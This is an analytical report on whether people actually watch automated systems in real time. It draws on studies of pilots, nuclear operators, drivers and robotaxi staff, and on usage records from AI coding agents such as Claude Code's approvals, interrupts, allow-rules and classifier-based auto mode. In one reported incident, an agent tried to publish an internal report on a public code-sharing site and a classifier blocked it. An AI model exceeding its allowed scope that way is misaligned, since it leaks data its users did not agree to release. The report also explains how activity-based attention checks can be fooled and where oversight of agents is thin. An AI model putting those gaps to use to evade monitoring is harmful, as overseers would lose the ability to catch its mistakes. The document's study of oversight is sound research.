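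In these experiments, the researchers made most of the decisions that an operator would normally make. They opened the display for the participants and kept them in front of it for the whole session. Missing a malfunction had no consequences for the participants, and the malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. The participants also had no log to read afterwards, so the experiments cannot show whether people watch a run less closely when they expect to review it later.

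Some of these differences would make real operators more attentive than the participants. A person whose own money or patient is at risk has a better reason to look than a volunteer watching four simulated gauges. But real operators are also free to leave, which could greatly reduce the share of failures they catch. If they had the display open for only one failure in five, and then performed like the constant-reliability group, they would catch about 7% of failures, or 16% if they performed like the attentive group.

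## Eye-tracking and video of pilots, drivers and plant operators

Researchers have used eye-trackers, cameras and long periods of observation to find out where pilots, nuclear plant operators and drivers choose to look.

### Pilots and the autopilot's modes

An airliner's autopilot has different modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent. Pilots select modes on a control panel, and short labels on the main flight display show which are active. The autopilot can also change modes without pilot input, so a pilot who doesn't read the labels can be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

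*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation, describes a simulator study of how pilots keep track of these modes. Twenty pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400, the only type of aircraft they flew at work. An experimenter played the other pilot. The researchers recorded each pilot's eye movements and afterwards tested how well the pilot understood the automation.

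The flight included ordinary complications, such as a runway change and air traffic control instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed route. The researchers also planted faults. They displayed a false label twice for the mode that controls climb and descent, and once for the mode that controls engine thrust. Finally, they removed the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is on the right path down to the runway, so the pilot had to notice that something was missing.

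Nadine Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the results in 2007. Pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active or missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they read a label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft.

These pilots always had the live view in front of them, so the chain from an available view to a changed outcome failed at the third and fourth links. Mumaw had asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation. The results pointed to gaps in the pilots' knowledge and to displays that made the automation hard to follow. A pilot who doesn't expect a mode change has little reason to look for one, so telling pilots to look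 more often would solve only part of the problem.

The missed labels also don't prove complacency by Moray's standard, because the researchers did not work out how often a pilot should read them. Speed and altitude change faster than the labels, and they eventually reveal many mode errors. In a 2006 eye-tracking experiment, Björklund and colleagues found that flight crews followed the autopilot's status in various ways and relied little on the labels. People who supervise an AI agent may do something similar when they look at the web page it has reached and skip its account of what it is doing. This can work well if the page reveals errors in time.

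Eye-tracking can also understate what pilots know. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that operators can be aware of something they never looked at. For example, a pilot may hear a colleague call out a mode change. The paper recommends combining eye-tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls.

The 747 study also tested pilots one at a time, whereas an airline crew has two, one of whom is assigned to monitor. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, noted that very little research had examined that role, and collected eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews. The second pilot could catch much of what the first misses, but only if they don't both overlook the same things.

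### Nuclear control rooms

The best evidence that people can monitor well over long periods comes from nuclear power plants. It contradicts a common assumption, which Roth describes in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that normal operation is placid and resembles a vigilance task. In a vigilance task such as Mackworth's clock, a participant waits for a rare signal while nothing else happens.

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, studied operators at two plants with different control room interfaces. They found that the operators' main difficulty was picking out and following up the changes that mattered when so much else was going on. At any time, some equipment is under maintenance, some instruments are unreliable, and some alarms are on for reasons the operators already know about.

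The operators did this actively, using very similar strategies at both plants. They made important information easier to see, suppressed meaningless changes, created information that the designers had not provided, and used the control room itself to reduce how much they had to remember. For instance, an operator who needs to know when a tank reaches a certain level can set an alarm for that level and attend to something else until it sounds. In doing so, operators use their knowledge of the plant to decide in advance what deserves their attention.

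The laboratory experiments could not have revealed this behaviour, because their participants had fixed displays and no reason to change them. These operators both watched and waited for alerts, some of which they wrote themselves, so the two are not strict alternatives. Most live views of AI agents give users much less control over displays and alerts. Users would have tools closer to those in the control room if they could ask for an alert whenever an agent opened a particular folder, or hide the routine file reads around that event.

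Mumaw, Roth and colleagues studied how operators monitor, so their study doesn't measure how often operators catch problems. Operators can work hard at monitoring and still miss things. Their strategies may even create new risks, since an operator who silences a nuisance alarm has to remember to turn it back on. Operators also need long training to know which changes in a plant are meaningless, while many people who run AI agents have no comparable knowledge of what an agent normally does.

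### Drivers over several weeks

Partial automation in cars steers within the lane and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with one such system, Pilot Assist, and recorded every trip on video. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel.

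The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US research organisation behind the study, announced in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that after a month drivers using partial automation were "more than 12 times as likely" to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The ratio makes the behaviour sound more common than it was. A later analysis of the same group put hands-off time in the last two weeks at 6.2% with Pilot Assist and 0.6% without it.

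That analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The first group drove before Volvo updated the cars' software, the second after an update that made the automated steering more continuous, and the third after a further update that strengthened the warnings to hold the wheel. For motorways and similar roads, the researchers coded what share of their time drivers spent on activities such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's screen.

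| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Second (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Third (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two groups, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, and more distracted afterwards. They seem to have watched the new system carefully until they trusted it. IIHS's summary of the research, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, which obscures the lower distraction in the first two weeks.

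The later increase is based on little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the second group used Pilot Assist on these roads for about 36 minutes in total, and the first group for about an hour. The third group's figures are more reliable because it used the system for almost eight hours in that period and 18 hours in the first two weeks. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time throughout.

The third group had the strongest warnings and the most distraction, but the warnings may not have caused it. The researchers had recruited these drivers by their weekly motorway mileage, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. "Distraction" also included fairly mild behaviour such as holding a phone, which occupies a hand but may leave the driver's eyes on the road. Across all their driving, these drivers held a phone 9% of the time but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time.

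### What attention reminders taught drivers

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), another IIHS study, looked at the reminders directly. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system judged attention by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it didn't detect this, it displayed an icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

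The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles. All but 2% ended at the silent first stage. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles (26%), while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5 (64%). Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before a reminder escalated.

Drivers acted on this knowledge, according to video from the seconds around each initial reminder. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Some silenced reminders with a knee or by turning a dial on the steering wheel.

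The reminders were a poor guide to attention from the start. In about half of the initial reminders that the researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. A driver who gets a reminder while watching the road learns that the car checks for movement of the wheel. OpenAI's watch mode similarly used activity as a substitute for attention, pausing when users were inactive, and people could probably have learned to keep it running by moving the mouse occasionally.

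Even so, the reminders probably did some good. Sixteen escalations ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver, and the weekly number fell from nine to one. Mueller and colleagues estimate that the total time drivers spent under a reminder barely changed, from about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week to 17 in the fourth, but drivers had replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. This may well be safer at motorway speed, because a long lapse leaves more time for something to go wrong, but the study did not measure crashes or near misses. It also had no group without reminders, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car.

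Reminders can also draw attention away from the task. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before an initial reminder but 56% while it was on, because they looked at the display to see what they needed to do. Pnina Gershon and colleagues found a comparable shift among 14 people driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system. When the automation switched itself off and they had to take over, the median share of glances at the road fell from 91% to 69%.

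### Robotaxi staff who wait for a request

Robotaxi companies have mostly stopped asking remote staff to watch their vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote assistance staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff respond when a truck requests help but cannot drive the truck themselves. Waymo was the most explicit, replying that its assistants "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". They respond to a request from one car, usually within seconds, then return to a general pool to wait for the next.

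Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car unless the software assigns it to them. As a last resort, they can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" for an individual vehicle until it sends a request for guidance.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some will be parked or charging. Waymo also reports more than four million miles of driving a week. If its cars averaged 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 would be moving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant, which is too many for one person to watch at once. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026,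 Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), but have since relaxed the rule.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office complains in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that the other companies did not give comparable staffing ratios and that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without these figures, it is hard to judge how much the cars depend on people. Waymo did disclose that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, so many requests do not mean that the car is stuck without human help.

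Assistants who wait for requests avoid long, dull watches, but they rely on the car to detect when it needs help. A car that misreads a situation with high confidence won't send a request, just as an AI agent that doesn't classify an action as risky won't display an approval prompt. Waymo accepts this and leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. Its assistants supply context that the car lacks.

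Remote assistants can supply the wrong context. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car asked for help and a person responded, so the failure came at the fourth link. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but this one did not. The report suggests that a delayed video feed or an assistant without a US driving licence might have been to blame, but offers no evidence for either.

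The companies monitor the assistants more closely than the assistants monitor the cars. May Mobility's managers observe staff in real time, and the company records their screens throughout each shift. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample. The companies therefore combine alerts during the trip with review afterwards, and continuously observe only a small number of people in one room.

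### Why some operators watch

Personal danger does not explain who watches. A driver who looks away at 60 miles per hour risks death, yet drivers in the third Volvo group spent a third of their time with the automation on doing something else. An operator who watches an AI agent book an appointment has far less at stake. The danger may have little influence because drivers rarely experience it, and each time they look away and nothing happens, looking away seems safer.

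The design of the job probably matters more. Nuclear operators are paid to understand the plant, and monitoring requires them to decide what to follow and how to display it. Partial automation leaves drivers with little to do except watch, and many use it to make driving less tedious. Pay alone isn't enough, since the test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was paid largely to watch.

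Giving operators some of the work back may help keep them engaged. For IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Alexandra Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas those from General Motors and Tesla stop steering. IIHS concluded that letting drivers share the steering may keep them more engaged. The survey relied on owners' own reports, and people who buy different brands may differ in other ways.

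Both high and low workloads affect monitoring. Nuclear operators had more information than they could use, so they filtered it. Motorway drivers had too little to do and found other activities, which competed with the road for their attention, as joystick steering did with the gauges in the laboratory. May Mobility tries to prevent this by keeping phones out of reach and blocking general web browsing. It also requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, which is sensible given how soon vigilance starts to decline. Aurora limits the use of personal devices and irrelevant conversation, but its shifts last 12 hours.

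Alerts seem to work best when they give operators information about the system. An alarm that a nuclear operator has set for a tank level, or a robotaxi's alert about a blocked lane, directs attention to a specific problem. Autopilot's reminders indicated only that a sensor had not detected the driver's hands, and drivers learned to trigger the sensor.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the groups differ in training, selection and equipment, and no researcher has moved the same people between the jobs. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the same Volvo drivers with and without automation, but those drivers chose when to switch it on.

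The operators also knew that researchers were studying them. The pilots were in a simulator with eye-tracking equipment, the drivers had cameras pointed at them, and the nuclear operators had visitors in the control room. This probably made them more attentive than usual, at least at first. If so, the driving studies underestimate distraction, and the nuclear study may show how operators monitor when they want to make a good impression.

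## Usage records from deployed AI agents

People who use an AI agent at work have less reason to think about being recorded than the pilots and drivers in these studies. The software still records when the agent started and stopped, which actions the user approved, and when the user stopped it early. A company that runs agents can add up these records over millions of runs, but they don't show what users looked at.

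Many of the published figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer.

### Fewer approvals and more interrupts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It divided Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

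At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes the rise in interrupts among experienced users to a different way of overseeing the agent. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

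Some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if nobody watched more closely, because users who switch off approval prompts can step in only by interrupting. But this would explain the whole rise only if users interrupted far more often in sessions without prompts. For example, if they interrupted 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without, an increase from 20% to 40% in the share of sessions without prompts would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else probably changes with experience too.

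Experienced users may interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. They may also have interrupted more often from the start. The comparison includes only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are probably unlike the average beginner, and many beginners will never reach 750 sessions.

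In records from Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The two results don't contradict each other, because an intervention is not necessarily an interrupt and a count per session depends on how many turns the session has. But it is awkward to treat a rise in interrupts as evidence of monitoring and a fall in interventions as good news too. Either number can change because the agent got better, the tasks got harder, or people changed how closely they watched.

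### What an interrupt proves

An interrupt proves that someone was present while the agent was running. It usually means that the operator had the display open and decided to act, but it doesn't prove that they understood what the agent was doing.

Anthropic had Claude use the surrounding conversation to classify the reasons for 500,000 interrupts. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second most common reason was a complaint that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the requirements. The list leaves out the less common reasons.

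A user can stop an agent that seems stuck without understanding its work, because they only need to notice that nothing is happening. The largest category, interruptions to supply missing context, is also ambiguous evidence of monitoring. A user may interrupt because they were watching and saw the agent edit the wrong file, or because they remembered just after pressing Enter that they hadn't said which file they meant.

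If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt about 3 in every 100 turns to add context or correct the agent, and about 1.5 because the agent is slow or does too much. In more than 90 turns, they don't interrupt at all. Some of those users were watching and saw no problem. An attentive user with a good agent and a user who has left the room should both produce records with almost no interrupts.

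The timing of interrupts would help separate these cases. An interrupt in the first few seconds suggests an afterthought, while one just after a mistaken action suggests the user was following along. A stronger test would compare turns in which the agent made a visible mistake with turns in which it didn't. If users are monitoring the agent, they should interrupt the turns with mistakes much more often, and soon after the mistake.

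The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, which leaves users little time to monitor the agent live. Checking only the result is usually sensible for turns this short. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Interrupt rates for turns that long would be better evidence of whether users monitor agents live than the average rate over all turns.

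Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to request approval or confirmation before an action. A user who waits for these questions is much like a robotaxi assistant, who responds when the car requests help.

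Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should ask whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". Not requiring approval for every action seems right, given how people treat approval prompts. But the monitoring standard would be easy to meet if a live view and a stop button were enough.

### Agents inside other companies' products

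Anthropic can see much less of the agents that other companies build on its models. It receives their requests through its API, the interface that connects outside software to Claude, but can't reliably link separate requests into one run. Its researchers therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge each one from its context.

Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanations are that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

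These percentages are upper limits. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for a person's instructions to the agent. At least 13% of simple calls and 33% of complex ones therefore had no visible human involvement. Someone may still have reviewed the work later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see.

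Human involvement covers much more than watching an agent in real time. The API figures also show that people are involved least often in the work that is hardest to check. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That proportion is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a log review would come too late to prevent them.

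### Prompts that people approve or switch off

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The high acceptance rate suggests that permission prompts may be weaker evidence of live oversight than expected, even though each one requires an answer.

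Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without looking, but careful users would produce the same rate if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless. The comparison with plans is suggestive, because the same kinds of user do push back when they have something worth reading. However, users can disagree with a plan over taste and priorities, which don't arise with a command to list the files in a folder. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command.

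Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, which are standing permissions for commands that match a pattern. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for Bash, the program that carries out typed commands. Some rules are narrow, but one that permits any Python program permits almost anything, since the agent can write a Python program that deletes files. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed every command outright and that another 43% had rules with the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share who had allowed nearly everything is between about a quarter and a half. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

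62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue" and describes a safer alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration.

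These habits should lower the approval rate, yet it is still 97%. Users write allow-rules for commands they would always approve, so the remaining prompts should include a higher proportion of doubtful ones. The people who still see prompts are also probably more cautious than those who switched them off.

### A default without the person

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode, so most individual users were no longer asked to approve each action by default. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks each tool call before it runs. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.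 In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Users who had set a different default kept it.

In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. A person could have prevented the same leak only by watching at that moment or reading a prompt carefully.

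The change makes approval records much less useful as evidence about people. Under the old default, a user's answers at least showed that someone was present, but the new one is designed to let an hour pass without any human input. The software company Gusto, which had adopted auto mode to stop engineers from bypassing the checks, found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block, so in the other 90% nobody was prompted to look by the classifier. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have code ready for review by morning, so its engineers have chosen to review the work afterwards and leave live monitoring to software.

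Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers).

### Why the flagged sessions don't settle it

To support the new default, Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that used manual approval or auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 or more out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm at that level occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

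These percentages don't show that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half, because they are shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag the two modes equally. In an invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions and 24 serious harms. If the pipeline flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, and catches all 24 harms in both, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. The modes are equally safe, but auto mode has more false alarms. Auto mode could plausibly attract more flags if blocked commands themselves make the pipeline more likely to flag a session, though Anthropic does not say how the flags arise.

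Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their mode. Someone about to change a production database may have kept manual approval on because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The opposite bias could also occur if people with the longest and most ambitious tasks adopted auto mode first.

It is also unclear how much manual review took place in the manual sessions. Broad allow-rules are common, so a session could count as manual even if most of its commands never triggered a prompt. The grading model may also miss the same kinds of harm that the classifier let through. Anthropic could remove most of these doubts by assigning modes at random and grading a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

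### More output than anyone could read

Anthropic's employees are an extreme case, because they use agents heavily and know how the agents work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined usage records with surveys, calendars and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

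At 6 to 1, an employee who spent the whole week watching one agent at a time would see about 17% of the agents' work, and at 19 to 1, about 5%. The ratio somewhat overstates the number of separate things to watch, because it adds up the hours of sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent gives parts of a task. Five sub-agents working on one job for ten minutes count as 50 minutes, though a single display might show all of their work.

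The agents also spend a great deal of time idle, though press accounts disagree about how much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a human accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions, but in the article's summary, the figure is 80% of delays. If delays took up a tenth of a session, that would be only 8% of the session. Park gives the figure as a share of interactive session time, as does 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also concludes from the report that agents spend more time waiting than working. The 80% is therefore almost certainly a share of session time.

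The 80% is time the agent spends waiting, when it can't do any damage, so it doesn't show how long agents run unsupervised or how long users are inattentive. A 45-second turn followed by a three-minute wait produces the same figure whether the user spends the wait reading the result closely, answering another agent, or sitting in a meeting.

The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours may also include waits of up to 30 minutes. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the count of agent hours leaves out only longer waits. In the extreme case, where 80% of the counted time was spent waiting, the agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour, and employees could have watched far more of their work than the ratio implies.

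Operators still couldn't read all of their agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues converted each week's output into reading time, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results for several departments.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
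| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 250 words a minute, an engineer would need more than ten working weeks to read what their agents write in one week. They don't need to read every word, since much of the output is presumably code that tests can check. But that reading speed is fast for anyone looking for mistakes, and the calculation leaves out the tool results in the log. These engineers can't review everything afterwards any more than they can watch everything live, so they have to decide what to skip.

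### Managing agents as a job

Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents for them. The report calls this "meta-work", which includes writing standing instructions, planning and reviewing agents' work, and making dashboards to monitor several agents at once. Some employees have one agent check another's output or sort requests from other agents. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of meta-work in interactive sessions rose from about 10% to 22%. In the infrastructure group it reached 29%, according to Hochstein.

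The 22% is a share of chats, not of employees' time, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports it. An automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so a brief question about a dashboard could count as much as an afternoon of programming. Monitoring is also only part of meta-work. The figures show that people increasingly work on supervising agents, but they don't show how much of that supervision happens in real time.

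This looks a lot like the nuclear operators who set their own alarms, though the agents' alerts seem to be worse. One engineer compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. An operator who can't tell how serious an alert is has to open each one, and loses much of the time that alerts should save.

Some evidence suggests that the unread work does no obvious harm. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Park reports no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds within 90 days. The comparison is sensible because it holds the person and the project constant. But people may give agents the easier pieces, and code with an error that nobody notices for 90 days counts as a success.

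Anthropic has an interest in how these findings look. Bot Mutiny relays doubts that outside researchers expressed to the *Guardian* about Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, with a stock market listing possibly weeks away. Anthropic has not released the raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. Still, if Anthropic had wanted only to advertise its agents, it would have had little reason to publish the finding that its staff can't keep up with them.

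### What nobody has counted

Anthropic has begun treating oversight as something to measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, as well as how much AI research AI performs and how the company allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes as one reason for concern that agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company verify such figures.

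Software, as well as people, can intervene. Auto mode checks actions before they happen, and a pipeline that flags finished sessions checks them afterwards. Both may examine every action while a person sees only what the software escalates. A company could therefore report that it checks all of its agents' actions even if its employees look at very few of them. Figures on oversight are hard to interpret unless they separate automated checks from human ones, and human checks during a run from those after it.

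Other firms have started to collect similar records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* sorts coding agents by how long their turns last. Jellyfish sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits if managers believe that agents need measuring, but this gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate how long they run. As with Anthropic's data, turn length doesn't show whether the user watched the agent work or left.

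Neither Anthropic's February study nor its August article reports how often people open a live view while an agent is working, or for how long. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of whether operators watch in real time. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week, but users may look at something else while the program is in use.

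For an agent that runs in the cloud, the company could log visits to the page that displays the run and compare their times with the start and end of the work. Viewing is harder to measure for a command-line agent, because the user types requests into the same window that displays the agent's actions, so the view is open by default. The software would have to record whether that window was in front, and some users would object to being tracked that way. Even then, a run would count as watched if the user left the window in front and walked away. Combined with the times of the agent's mistakes, though, such records could show whether people who had the view open stopped bad runs sooner than people who didn't.

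## Interviews and fieldwork with people who run AI agents

Usage records can't show whether anyone watched a run that nobody interrupted. Researchers can ask operators, although people may misremember what they looked at or be reluctant to admit they didn't look.

### Seventeen experienced developers

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Twelve used agents for work every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part.

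The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance (for example, by listing things the agent must never delete), planning the work with the agent, monitoring the run in real time, and reviewing it afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never sought out an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it usually only glanced. Dhanorkar and colleagues give no count, and their sample was small and drawn mostly from one company, so it can't establish how common live monitoring is. The lack of monitoring is still notable because these developers understood agents better than most users do and had good reason to worry about mistakes.

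Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the tasks were too short to be worth watching. Developers split their work into small pieces during planning, and one said an agent typically finished a piece in "a few dozen seconds to a minute".

This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. One developer, whose agents ran for 15 to 20 minutes, was glad that they showed their reasoning but said, "I don't read through every single thing it does". He read the plan and the final result, and didn't care what happened in between. If short tasks were the only reason for not watching, we would expect him to have watched more than the others.

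### What made developers look

Some developers noticed trouble through indirect cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had learned that an agent started doing things he hadn't asked for after he had used it for 30 minutes to an hour. Such cues take almost no attention to monitor and work well for spotting an agent that is stuck or has lost track of its instructions, but they don't catch mistakes that happen quickly, such as deleting the wrong folder.

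Reading the agent's explanations wouldn't necessarily solve this. Another developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and it sounded so confident that he couldn't tell which explanations were wrong.

Developers who spotted a problem during a run often struggled to fix it. They could pause the agent and give it the missing information, but two found this inefficient and unreliable. One said a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so he stopped it, rewrote his instructions and started again.

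If operators usually respond to a failure by starting again, watching in real time saves only the time left in the failed run, which is less than a minute for a one-minute task.

### Shortcuts in post hoc review

Reviewing the finished code is hard work too. Developers found agents' code harder to understand than their own, and whenever they asked for a fix, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. The amount of code to review has also grown. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code before agents to between 10,000 and 20,000.

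How carefully developers reviewed code depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of serious production code because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to make reviewing manageable.

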